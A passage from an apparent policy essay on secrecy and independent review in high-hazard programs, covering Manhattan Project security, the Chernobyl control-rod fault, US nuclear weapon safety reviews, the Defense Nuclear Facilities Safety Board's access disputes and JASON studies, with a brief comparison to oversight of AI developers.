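The best argument for Groves's policy is that both men worked at the one site where Oppenheimer had relaxed the rules. Stricter compartments might have reduced what they could hand over, but because they worked on the bomb itself, they would have known a good deal under any rules. Neither had been admitted as a safety reviewer, but a third spy, George Koval, gained wide access through safety work, because his job at Oak Ridge was to monitor radiation around the plant. Vetting had failed in all three cases. Groves was also willing to override it. In July 1943 he ordered Oppenheimer's clearance "without delay", over the doubts of Army counterintelligence, because the project could not do without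 him.

Manhattan Project officials did not know how badly they had failed to keep the project's secrets. They wrote in a 1944 internal history that prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from foreign spies. That page stayed classified for decades, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* (2017) recounts.

Groves applied need-to-know to Congress as well. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, he and the War Department told nobody there about the project until early 1944, when they needed at least $600 million for the next year and could no longer hide the cost in the Army's budget. Officials then briefed three House leaders and, in June, four senators on the project's history and cost, the bomb's likely power and its place in the war. The seven promised not to tell their colleagues what the money was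 for, and most members accepted their assurances.

The press could not make up for the lack of outside scrutiny. In late 1943, a *Washington Post* columnist wrote that a Senate committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, and the Office of Censorship had the story withdrawn.

In February 1945 Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the committee that approved spending, told the War Department that he had heard rumors of extravagance and waste, and demanded to inspect the sites before he approved more money. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and another congressman persuaded him not to object on the House floor, in exchange for a later visit. That May, he and four other members of the committee spent two days at Oak Ridge with Groves as their guide. They went home satisfied that the government had spent the money well. No senators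 inspected a plant until after Japan's surrender, and by then Fuchs had given Moscow much of what it needed to copy the bomb.

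## Soviet reactors: a known fault that did not reach the operators

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, helped by information from Fuchs. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which later ran the country's nuclear weapons industry, also designed the RBMK, a reactor for civilian power stations. On April 26, 1986, the RBMK in unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. Its operators had just pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the shutdown probably made the power surge worse. The designers had known for more than two years that the control rods could have this effect.

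The main source on the fault is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, in which advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) revised their 1986 report. They attached a 1991 study by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg. The commission worked for the Soviet nuclear regulator, which had its own reasons to blame the designers. But a second Soviet group, which included the head of the design institute, conceded the main faults in another report in the same volume.

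### Why boiling, and then braking, could raise the power

The core of an RBMK was a stack of graphite 7 meters high and nearly 12 meters across. About 1,660 vertical tubes ran through it and held the uranium fuel. Water flowed up past the fuel and boiled, and the steam drove the turbines.

In most Western reactors, water slows the neutrons, as it did in the uranium solutions at Oak Ridge, so the chain reaction weakens if the water boils away. In an RBMK, the graphite did most of the slowing and stayed in place when the water boiled, while the water mainly absorbed neutrons. More steam therefore meant less absorption, as the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* explains. More neutrons were left to split uranium, so the power rose and the extra heat boiled more water. Engineers call this effect a positive void coefficient, the voids being steam bubbles.

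With fresh fuel and extra absorbers in the core, boiling reduced the power. As the fuel aged, plants removed the absorbers to get more energy from each load, and boiling began to increase the power instead. Physicists measure such effects in units of β, the share of neutrons, under 1%, that appear with a delay after a nucleus splits. A reactor can be controlled only because the chain reaction depends on these delayed neutrons. Above 1 β the reaction can grow without them, and the power can multiply in a fraction of a second. The designers had calculated that losing the cooling water would add 2 β at first, after which the reactor would shut itself down. Calculations from 1980 onward gave 5 β and no shutdown.

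Operators controlled the power with 211 rods that absorb neutrons. When they pulled a rod out, water would have filled its channel and wasted neutrons, so the designers hung a 4.5-meter length of graphite below most of the rods. With the rod fully out, this graphite sat in the middle of the core, with about 1.25 meters of water above and below it. As the rod came back down, its absorbing part entered the top of the core while the graphite pushed water out of the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the lower core sped up until the absorber arrived. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

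This did little harm while many rods were already partway in, because their absorbing parts began to work at once. Operators tracked the rods in the core as an "operating reactivity margin", expressed as an equivalent number of standard rods. The Shteynberg commission cites research done after the accident, which found that an emergency shutdown slowed the reaction strongly when the margin was about 30 rods. With a margin of 15, it slowed the reaction only weakly for the first six seconds, and with 7 it sped the reaction up for the first eight.

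The core was also so large that its top and bottom could behave almost like separate reactors. Chan and Dastur (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000*, calculated that a shutdown at Chernobyl would have raised reactivity if neutrons were densest towards the two ends of the core, but lowered it if they were densest in the middle.

### Who knew, and when

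The first serious warning came on November 30, 1975, at the Leningrad plant, which had the first RBMK. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, reconstruct the night mostly from memoirs. An engineer taking one turbine out of service disconnected the wrong one, and the reactor shut down automatically. When the crew brought it back up, a fuel tube burst and radioactive material escaped.

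The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the tube, but a commission of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building understood that the design was at fault. In May 1976 it called for urgent work on the effects of a sudden increase in steam. The Kurchatov Institute, which led the scientific work on the RBMK, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, but Chernobyl still lacked one ten years later. According to the Shteynberg commission, nobody told the people in charge of running RBMKs the real causes.

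Some information about the Leningrad accident did reach Chernobyl. Yusov and colleagues mention that Vitaly Borets, an engineer from Chernobyl, was training at Leningrad at the time, though he did not see the accident itself. The authorities also changed the rules. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, recalled in Nuclear Engineering International that after Leningrad, crews needed the chief engineer's permission to run with a margin below 26 rods and had to shut down below 15. Staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the limits were meant to help them keep the power even across the core. Dyatlov went to prison for his part in the Chernobyl accident and was defending himself, but the IAEA's advisers reached the same conclusion about what operators believed. The crews had been given a rule without an explanation, which Feynman had refused to do at Oak Ridge.

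In November and December 1983, physicists measured the rod effect directly while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl unit 4, which later exploded. On December 23 the Kurchatov Institute wrote that an emergency shutdown after a drop to half power might add reactivity, and that a more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The physicists' startup commissions proposed better rods and a limit on how many could be fully withdrawn at once.

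The design institute sent its own letter on February 2, 1984. The history website Forgotten Chernobyl has an unofficial translation of what is almost certainly this letter, although the reference number differs from the one the Shteynberg commission gives. Yuri Cherkashov, the institute's deputy head, described the mechanism correctly and mentioned that it had appeared at Chernobyl units 3 and 4. He also gave reasons not to worry. The 24 emergency rods together had added only 0.03 β, and nobody had seen any increase when all the rods fell at once, including those partway in. He called the effect a known phenomenon on which decisions had already been made. While the institute studied better rods, he wrote, plants should leave no more than 150 rods fully withdrawn and keep the others inserted at least half a meter.

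Cherkashov's mailing list identified several institutes only by post-box numbers, a standard Soviet way to hide who they were. It also named the directors of the RBMK plants, including Viktor Bryukhanov of Chernobyl. The warning therefore probably reached the plant, but nobody changed the operating procedures or explained the effect to the crews. Apparently many specialists thought that the dangerous conditions would never occur. The advice was also too weak. The Shteynberg commission calculated that a crew could have followed it with a margin of only three to five rods.

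### What the crew of unit 4 had to go on

By April 1986 the crew of unit 4 knew that they had to keep a margin of 15 rods, but not that the emergency shutdown depended on it. The plant's procedures did not list the margin as an important parameter. The control room had no convenient display of it, and the computer that calculated it was about 50 meters away and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. No alarm sounded if the margin fell too low. No rule forbade long operation at low power, where the reactor was least stable and the crew had to rely on detectors outside the core.

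The test was meant to show whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running during a power cut. While the crew were reducing power for it, the reactor dropped unexpectedly to 30 megawatts of heat or less, about 1% of full power. Xenon, a neutron-absorbing by-product of the reaction, was building up in the core. To get back to even 200 megawatts, the crew had to pull out almost all the rods. They then ran the test at that level, although the plan called for at least 700. Specialists later calculated from the recorded data that the margin had been eight rods.

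At 1:23:40 a.m. an operator pressed the emergency button, and the commission could not establish why. Three seconds later, alarms signaled that the power was rising too fast. The rods jammed before they were fully in. INSAG-7 describes the rod effect as probably decisive but leaves open what started the surge, since a pump failure or a burst tube could also have destroyed the reactor.

### The 1986 account and its revision

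In August 1986 a Soviet delegation led by Valery Legasov, a chemist from the Kurchatov Institute, presented the official explanation to the IAEA in Vienna. The delegation blamed "an extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the crew. It discussed the steam effect but left out the fault in the rods. The agency's advisers could not check the rules the crew had supposedly broken, but they found the account plausible and based their first report on it.

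Some Soviet specialists had already given a better explanation. Five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute wrote to its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the design of the core and the rods had caused it. Volkov wrote to the country's leaders on May 9, and by the end of the month a group of experts from the power ministry had come to a similar view. But the council that discussed the causes in June put the blame entirely on the crew. Its chairman was Aleksandrov, who had been scientific leader of the Leningrad project.

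Foreign analysts then found the fault without being told about it. Some of them could not reproduce the surge from steam alone using the data released in Vienna, so they looked for another mechanism and proposed the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987. This is good evidence that outsiders could have found the problem earlier if they had seen the design and realistic operating data, although the foreign analysts already knew there was an explosion to explain.

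INSAG-7 changed several of the 1986 findings:

| 1986 account | Revised view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Running below 700 megawatts broke the rules. | No such rule existed, though there should have been one. |
| An operator's mistake made the power collapse before the test. | Newer reports suggested no operator error as such. |
| The crew blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor. | Normal procedures required them to block it at low power, and it might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier. |
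| The crew broke the rule on the rod margin. | They did, but the main danger was that this strengthened the steam effect and turned the shutdown into an accelerator. |

The advisers remained highly critical of the crew's decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was in a state nobody had planned for.

Still, the Vienna meeting gave foreigners information they could check, whereas they had received none after an earlier accident at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant in the Urals. Cooling had failed in a tank of liquid radioactive waste, which dried out and exploded. Russian Life (2006) lists the explosion of September 29, 1957, first among significant Soviet and Russian nuclear incidents. The authorities moved thousands of people out of the contaminated area but did not publicly admit the accident until 1989. When the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described it in a British magazine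 in 1976, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story. Other countries stored similar waste in tanks, but for three decades their engineers could not study what had gone wrong at Mayak.

### How much of this was secrecy

Secrecy explains fairly well why the operators knew so little. Officials hid the causes of the Leningrad accident from the people who could have repeated it, and no independent engineer could read the design and question it. The IAEA's advisers thought that independent review would "surely" have exposed the faults, which seems right. But by 1984 the designers had already found the rod effect and written to the plants about it. Secrecy does not explain why the designers, or the plant managers who received the letter, did so little.

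Part of the reason was that they had not worked out how bad the fault could get. Soviet computing was poor, and models able to simulate the whole core in three dimensions became available only shortly before the accident. Money and production targets also mattered, because the extra absorbers that would have made boiling safer reduced the energy from each load of fuel, and the bonus system rewarded staff for meeting output plans. Industrial capacity largely determined the choice of reactor. According to IChemE, experts had recommended a different type for Chernobyl, but only one Soviet factory had the expertise to make it.

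A strong regulator inside the secret system could have forced the designers to address the fault. The Shteynberg commission found that the design broke nine articles of the Soviet Union's own nuclear safety rules. The designers were supposed to list any violations and get approval for them, but they listed none, and three state supervisory bodies approved the safety report in 1975. One of these, the committee for nuclear safety, was part of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building until 1984. Its inspectors could see secret designs, but they answered to the ministry that had produced those designs. An expert review in 1984 proposed bringing older RBMKs partly into line with the rules, but it overlooked some of the characteristics that mattered most in the 1986 accident.

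Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident* says that plans to upgrade the reactors existed but moved very slowly or not at all. Within six weeks of the explosion, the authorities announced that the minimum margin would double to 30 rods and that plants would reset the upper stops so that the full-length rods always stayed at least 1.2 meters inside the core. The startup physicists had asked in 1983 for limits on fully withdrawn rods.

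## US nuclear weapons: safety faults found by insiders and by an outside panel

For much of the Cold War, engineers in the American nuclear weapons program knew that a fire or a plane crash might set off some of their bombs, and they struggled to get the bombs fixed. Like the Soviet reactor designers, they had found the fault themselves and told people who could have corrected it. No American weapon has produced an accidental nuclear explosion, so nobody can say how likely one was.

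### The two bombs at Goldsboro

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs, each with the force of several million tons of TNT. The Air Force kept armed bombers flying at the time in case of a Soviet attack. For either bomb to explode, its safety pins had to come out, its parachute had to open, a timer had to start a high-voltage battery, and a switch had to move from "safe" to "armed".

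Engineers at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that designs most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, examined what was left after the crash. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarizes their findings. As the plane came apart, it pulled out the first bomb's pins, as a deliberate release would have. The parachute opened and the arming sequence began, but the switch stayed at "safe" and the bomb landed almost intact. The second bomb's parachute failed to open, so the timer never started the battery. The shock of the crash turned that bomb's switch indicator to "armed", but it also broke the contacts the bomb needed to fire.

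In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote a harsher assessment. Lincoln Daily News (2013) reports that he counted four safety mechanisms on the bomb. One had no effect in the air, and the breakup of the plane disabled two more. Jones called the last "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" (quoted in KVPR, 2013). That switch worked on the bomb that came closest to exploding, but Jones argued that a crash can send stray current down the wrong wire, and that a simple switch responds to stray current as it would to a real command.

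The public could not read his memo until 2013, when the writer Eric Schlosser obtained it through a freedom of information request. Before the accident, even the designers had trouble getting information. The armed services were reluctant to provide accident data for a 1959 Sandia study, which urged the Pentagon to set up a channel for reporting accidents to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then ran the weapons program. In 1958, a military briefer had told President Eisenhower that the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero".

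### Strong links and weak links

In 1968 a senior Pentagon official, Carl Walske, set numerical safety standards for new weapons. The chance of a premature nuclear explosion had to be no more than one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in any accident. The bombs at Goldsboro had nothing that could reliably meet the accident standard. In 1972 Sandia developed a system that could, and the Air Force received the first bombs equipped with it in 1977.

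The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) describes the system's three parts. First, barriers enclose the components that fire the bomb and keep out stray electricity. Power can enter this "exclusion region" only through devices called strong links.

Each strong link blocks current until it receives a particular signal. One responds to a coded input from the operator, and the other to motion that matches the weapon's intended flight, such as its spin. A short circuit is very unlikely to imitate either. Tests gave engineers confidence that a single strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the two fail independently, the chance of both failing is below 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. This multiplication would be wrong if the same accident could defeat both links, so the designers used two different kinds of signal.

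A fierce enough fire could still destroy the strong links and the barriers, so the designers added a weak link. This is a part, such as a capacitor (which stores electrical charge), that the bomb needs in order to detonate but that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links. In a fire, the weak link should fail first and leave the bomb unable to explode.

### Peurifoy's campaign

Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973. By the end of that year he had concluded that the older weapons carried by aircraft were a serious risk, because the Air Force kept many of them on alert, where they could be caught in a fire or crash. He wanted to refit them with the new system.

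*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) gives the fullest account of what followed. William Stevens was a safety engineer who worked with Peurifoy for years and plainly took his side. He writes that when Sandia's top managers heard the proposal in February 1974, some were indifferent and others opposed it. The opponents argued that a refit would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research.

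In November 1974 Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, sent the warning to the Atomic Energy Commission in a letter. He proposed retiring or refitting seven types of weapon over the next decade and replacing four others. He also asked that the defense secretary be told about the risk and that the military limit alerts with these weapons to absolutely necessary missions.

Officials mostly responded by asking for more studies. Sandia's engineers tried to persuade them with an exhibit of weapon parts damaged by fire and crushing, some from real accidents. According to Stevens, two of the most senior officials responsible for the stockpile reacted angrily when they saw it. By 1990 about 5,000 people had attended the briefing, so ignorance among cleared officials cannot explain the delay.

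A formal review in the mid-1970s could not predict, for any weapon, how severe an accident would have to be to cause a nuclear explosion. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that, since no weapon had exploded so far, they could study the problem further while better weapons gradually arrived. Sandia then identified four weapons that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979, but the government did not begin modifying weapons until 1984.

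The longest dispute was over the SRAM-A, a nuclear missile that bombers carried while on alert at their bases. Peurifoy's staff feared a fire during an engine-start drill, or another plane crashing into a loaded bomber. In early 1988 he invited the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the defense and energy departments, to a briefing at Sandia but got no reply. The next year he asked Sandia's lawyers whether the laboratory had done enough to warn the government, and they said it had.

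Peurifoy finally made progress, partly by luck. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, and he heard Peurifoy speak during a visit to Sandia. Glenn raised the issue with the energy secretary, James Watkins, which led to a briefing for Watkins and the defense secretary, Dick Cheney. Stevens says Peurifoy's boss at first refused to approve his travel to the briefing.

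The missiles stayed on alert for almost another year. In the spring of 1990 the directors of the weapons laboratories told Congress about their concerns, and in May the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had decided to keep the missiles on alert. Cheney took them off alert in June, about 16 years after Fowler's letter. The effect of the publicity is hard to separate from that of the briefings, a safety study already under way and the end of the Cold War. But private warnings had failed for years, and the missiles came off alert within weeks of the story.

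### The Drell panel

Also in June 1990, the House Armed Services Committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, commissioned an independent review of nuclear weapons safety. It chose three physicists: Sidney Drell of Stanford University, who led the panel; John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory; and Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. All three were long-standing government advisers familiar with the program, but they reported to Congress and did not depend on the departments that built and used the weapons.

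Watkins promised his department's full cooperation. The panel received formal briefings and visited a submarine base and a bomber base, but did not get to see Army weapons in the field. In December 1990 it published most of its report and put its assessments of individual weapons in a classified chapter. No one seems to have accused its members of leaking a weapon design.

Even the public part was critical. Only 52% of the stockpile had the modern electrical safety system, and only 25% had insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident than the conventional explosive that bombs use to compress their plutonium. Conventional explosive can go off in a crash and scatter plutonium over roughly 100 square kilometers, even without a nuclear explosion. Insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead that uses it must be larger and heavier.

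This tradeoff mattered most for the Trident II, the Navy's new submarine missile. Its W88 warheads used conventional explosive and sat in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor, whose fuel could also detonate. If a crew dropped the missile while loading it, the motor might explode and drive fragments into the sides of the warheads. That could scatter plutonium or possibly cause a nuclear explosion. The Navy had wanted maximum range with eight warheads. The panel calculated that switching the third stage to fuel that was very hard to detonate would reduce the range by less than 4%. Switching to insensitive explosive in the warheads would require smaller nuclear explosions, about 10% less range, or seven warheads instead of eight. Crews could also avoid the loading danger by attaching the warheads after the missile was in its tube.

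Earlier computer simulations of such accidents were two-dimensional, which generally meant treating a weapon as symmetrical around an axis. In a real accident, fragments may strike it on one side or in several places at once. By the late 1980s, computers were fast enough to model this in three dimensions. According to the House Armed Services Committee report, the results showed that the old models were inadequate and sometimes misleading, and that for some warheads the risk of an unintended nuclear explosion was greater than people had believed.

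Scientists inside the program had done those calculations, and insiders had also found most of the other faults. Two earlier reviews had reached similar conclusions about the process. A presidential task group complained in 1985 about the long wait for modifications, and a group convened by the Energy Department warned in 1988 that the potential for a nuclear weapon accident would stay "unacceptably high" until the government resolved the outstanding issues. Both groups had expertise and access, and their work led to some new committees. The Drell panel could also explain the problem to the public and to the legislators who funded the weapons.

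The panel had no power to order repairs, and the results were mixed. Cheney made the SRAM-A's removal from alert permanent in December 1990, shortly before the panel's report came out. The government had already modified some nuclear artillery shells, a quick fix that the panel praised as exemplary. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a 1995 review by the Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy group, judged that the panel's concerns had been mostly resolved, largely because the government had retired older weapons. But the Navy kept the W88 with its conventional explosive. The panel had called for a policy review of that choice, and such a review could find the risk acceptable.

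### Asking rival laboratories to find each other's mistakes

The panel also objected to how the military reviewed its own weapons. Two existing committees examined the safety of each system, but the service that would use the weapon always chaired them, and most of their members reported to that service. An officer who delayed a weapon might damage his career.

The panel proposed standing "red teams" instead. Los Alamos and Livermore would lead the reviews of each other's warheads, and Sandia would examine complete weapon systems. Nobody could review a weapon they had helped to develop. Reviewers could take disputes with the designers as far as the defense and energy secretaries. The designers would bear the burden of proving that a weapon was safe. Congress later required the laboratories to use red teams in their yearly assessments of the stockpile.

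Rival laboratories are unusually good reviewers of secret work. Their staff already have clearances, computer codes and experience, and competition gives them a reason to look for mistakes. Livermore's recalculation of the Castle Bravo test is an example, though it came about 70 years after the explosion. The laboratories could also report problems jointly. In 1975 Los Alamos and Livermore warned that new analysis had revealed a possible danger in how the military stored its weapons. The warning led to a study that lasted about two years.

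However, both laboratories get most of their money from the same department, and their scientists may share blind spots. For years neither could run realistic three-dimensional calculations. The government has therefore also used academic reviewers from JASON. Competing AI developers would have the same weakness as the laboratories if a government asked them to check each other.

### The safety board and its right of access

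Congress created a permanent outside reviewer in 1988, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). It reviews the plants and laboratories where the Energy Department makes, maintains and dismantles weapons, and it has staff with security clearances and resident inspectors at major sites. Sosson (2026) acknowledges in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* that the department both operates and regulates these facilities. Without the board, it would be judging its own safety.

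The president appoints the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. They can investigate and make recommendations but cannot fine anyone or shut down a plant. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38*, the department must respond publicly to the recommendations but does not have to follow them. This arrangement works only if the board can see enough to make good recommendations and people outside the department can read them.

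The board has published a lot about secret sites without disclosing weapon designs. In 2026, for example, it warned Congress about a fire in a glove box, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves, at the Los Alamos plutonium plant. Horwath (2026) reports in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* that it was the fourth preventable fire of this kind since 2023. Most of the plant's glove boxes lacked the required automatic fire suppression.

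In May 2018 the department tried to narrow the board's access with an internal directive, Order 140.1. The order let officials withhold drafts and internal deliberations, and it barred the board from many lower-hazard facilities. It also defined the public as people beyond the site boundary, which excluded the workers. The board objected that the order conflicted with its legal powers.

Congress largely took the board's side. The defense authorization act for 2020 guaranteed the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, staff and information it considers necessary, and stated that its work covers employees. The energy secretary may refuse information to someone who lacks a clearance or a need to know, but must do so in writing. The board reports these refusals to Congress every six months. The department revised its order, and an agreement in 2022 seemed to end the dispute.

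The same act made it easier for the board to lose its quorum. It stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired, as GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains. When the former chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, two members remained, one short of the quorum of three, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Thomas Summers left in October, and Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reported that this made Patricia Lee the only member, with a term ending in October 2027. She was still the only member in the summer of 2026. Without a quorum, the board cannot issue formal recommendations, which the department must answer, but its staff can still inspect sites and give advice.

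Access then became worse. In April 2026 Lee (2026) asked the department either to grant the staff's outstanding requests or to deny them formally. In a July letter to Congress, the DNFSB (2026) said there had been delays but no formal denials as of January. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported that the department had refused eight requests since January, and some of the refusals withdrew access that the staff had held for years. The refusals also prevented a review of electrical testers at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and takes apart nuclear weapons. Workers there rely on the testers to protect nuclear explosives from stray electricity, the hazard that had worried Jones after Goldsboro.

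The department argues that the board lacks jurisdiction over these matters, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), published on the campaign website nuclear-news. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) lists the material at issue: unredacted reports from top officials, operational databases and schedules of highly hazardous activities. Officials may have good reasons to protect some of it, since a spy might well want the schedules. But inspectors also need the schedules to know when to be present, and the board's staff already hold clearances.

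In July the board also stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports and other technical documents while it worked with the department on a review of sensitive information, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. Some findings have come out since, including a September staff report that described two near accidents at the department's underground waste site in New Mexico, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026).

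## JASON: cleared outside scientists

Two of the three physicists on the 1990 weapons panel, Sidney Drell and Charles Townes, had been involved from the start in JASON, a group of scientists who hold clearances and study secret problems for the US government. JASON has met every summer since 1960. Its members have advised on missile defense, communication with submarines and the verification of test bans. They once told the State Department that the noises some diplomats blamed for a mysterious illness came from crickets, not from a microwave weapon. Most members are professors, so they can give an agency an unwelcome answer without losing their jobs.

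### How JASON works

Garwin, a JASON member who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, described the group's routine in *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing* (1995). Members do most of their work in six or seven weeks each summer and also meet in Washington for a few days in spring and fall. At the time, about 50 members wrote around ten substantial reports each summer, and about half of JASON's reports were unclassified. By 2026 the group had about 70 members, according to a Pentagon notice on HigherGov, a website that tracks federal contracts.

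JASON's members choose its new members. The Federation of American Scientists (2020) argues that this stops an administration from filling JASON with political allies, as it says the Trump administration did with another Pentagon advisory board. Government agencies pay for the studies, mostly through a Pentagon contract with MITRE, a nonprofit that also runs federally funded research centers. The agency that commissions a study sets the questions, supplies the briefings and controls the release of the report.

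### The 1995 study of nuclear testing

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and by 1995 it was negotiating a treaty to ban all such tests. The Pentagon wanted the treaty to allow explosions equivalent to up to 500 tons of TNT, in case a serious fault appeared in an important weapon. Others wanted to keep "hydronuclear" tests, which release nuclear energy equivalent to less than four pounds of TNT. The Energy Department asked JASON how much tests of various sizes would add to confidence in the existing arsenal.

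Drell led the study. Four of the 14 authors had spent their careers in the weapons laboratories, including Robert Peurifoy, who had campaigned to fix Sandia's older bombs. They made the team less independent but its conclusions harder to dismiss as amateur work. The team reviewed the weapons one type at a time, looking at past tests, signs of aging and how much more powerful each explosion was than it needed to be.

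The argument was about the primary, the first stage of a hydrogen bomb, which must explode strongly enough to set off the second. Designers "boost" it with a small amount of gas that undergoes fusion. A 500-ton test is just large enough to show this fusion starting. Supporters of testing said engineers could extrapolate from this to the full explosion, and so check a primary they had rebuilt to fix an aging problem.

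Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) accepted in *Nuclear Testing* that 500-ton tests would have some value, but only if they continued indefinitely. A few years of testing could not reveal faults in weapons that engineers would rebuild decades later, and a treaty that allowed such tests regularly would no longer be a test ban. Garwin added that nobody had shown that the early burn was a good indicator of how aging affected the full explosion. The tests would miss problems if aging affected the early burn less than the full explosion, and raise false alarms if it affected the early burn more.

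Smaller tests would be even less useful. Results from explosions of up to 100 tons would be partial and possibly misleading. To keep a hydronuclear test small enough, engineers have to change the primary so drastically that they learn little about the real weapon. A very serious fault might require a test of more than 10,000 tons, in which case the country could withdraw from the treaty. The team recommended simpler ways to keep the weapons reliable, such as replacing the boost gas more often, along with close inspection and careful rebuilding of worn parts.

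The four-page summary was unclassified, but a senator read from it in a debate on August 4, before the Energy Department had cleared it for release. He was arguing to spend $50 million on hydronuclear tests, and Garwin says he took the passage out of context. The department then released the whole summary. A week later, President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size.

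It is uncertain how much JASON contributed to that decision. The Independent's *US backs end to nuclear testing* reported that Clinton had overruled the Pentagon and that the experts' report seemed to have decided the matter. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995), Clinton's adviser Robert Bell denied that anyone had been overruled. He said the agencies' recommendation was unanimous and that other countries were very unlikely to accept a 500-ton limit. France had also just moved toward a complete ban. The study probably made the decision easier to defend, and Clinton's promise to consider leaving the treaty in an emergency closely matched its advice.

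Critics questioned the group's consistency and motives. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* pointed out that Drell's 1990 panel had said tests were necessary. The two positions may be compatible, because the 1995 study assumed the United States would develop no new weapon designs, which removes a major reason to test. In September a senator who had quoted the study a month earlier called it "a political report, not a technical report", according to the Congressional Record (1995). He said its conclusions were largely decided in advance and that some members of the group supported hydronuclear experiments. The public could not settle the question from the four pages it could read, because much of the supporting analysis was classified.

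### How long plutonium pits last

A pit is the plutonium core of a primary, and the plutonium's radioactivity slowly damages its structure. The United States stopped making pits in large numbers in 1989 and later proposed a new factory. Martz and Schwartz (2003), in *Plutonium*, called the minimum lifetime of existing pits a key variable in deciding how big the factory should be and when to build it. Earlier estimates had put that minimum at roughly 45 to 60 years.

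Los Alamos and Livermore spent several years on a better estimate, and Congress required JASON to review it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the weapons, gave JASON six questions to answer. Laboratory scientists briefed the group repeatedly between July 2004 and June 2006. Their evidence came from computer simulations, records of past nuclear tests that used pits of different ages, and experiments on plutonium. In some experiments, they mixed in a faster-decaying form of plutonium so that the samples would accumulate many decades of damage in a few years.

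Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007) explain in *Pit Lifetime* how the laboratories turned this evidence into a number of years. Each primary has a margin, M, the amount by which its expected performance exceeds what the weapon needs. There is also an uncertainty, U, in these figures. Aging reduces the margin, and the pit reaches the end of its life when M is no larger than U. In the simplest case, engineers know accurately that the margin shrinks by an amount S each year, and the lifetime is

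T = (M₀ − U₀) / S,

where M₀ and U₀ are the values for a new pit. With an invented margin of 10, an uncertainty of 4 and a yearly loss of 0.05, the pit lasts 120 years. With a margin of only 4.5, it lasts 10 years, and a slightly larger uncertainty of 4.25 cuts that to 5. For weapons with small margins, therefore, the answer depends heavily on how analysts handle errors. Hemley and colleagues wrote that the real issue for such weapons was less the aging than the margins and uncertainties they had when new.

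JASON judged the laboratories' method scientifically valid. It concluded that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years as far as plutonium was concerned, and that the laboratories had clear ways to deal with the others. NNSA's *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006) gave the laboratories' own figure as at least 85 years for most pits. JASON also identified a gap in the laboratories' work, which had measured how age changes plutonium's strength when it deforms slowly, although in a weapon it deforms extremely fast.

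In this case the outsiders mostly confirmed what insiders had found. Their review still mattered because the two laboratories had a stake in how much new production the country needed, and a longer lifetime weakened the case for a factory. NNSA accepted that aging plutonium would not affect reliability for decades. In 2009, another JASON study found no evidence that aging and refurbishment had made it riskier to certify the existing warheads. Lewis (2009), an arms control specialist, wrote in *JASON LEP Study* that this finding should end plans to replace those warheads with new designs.

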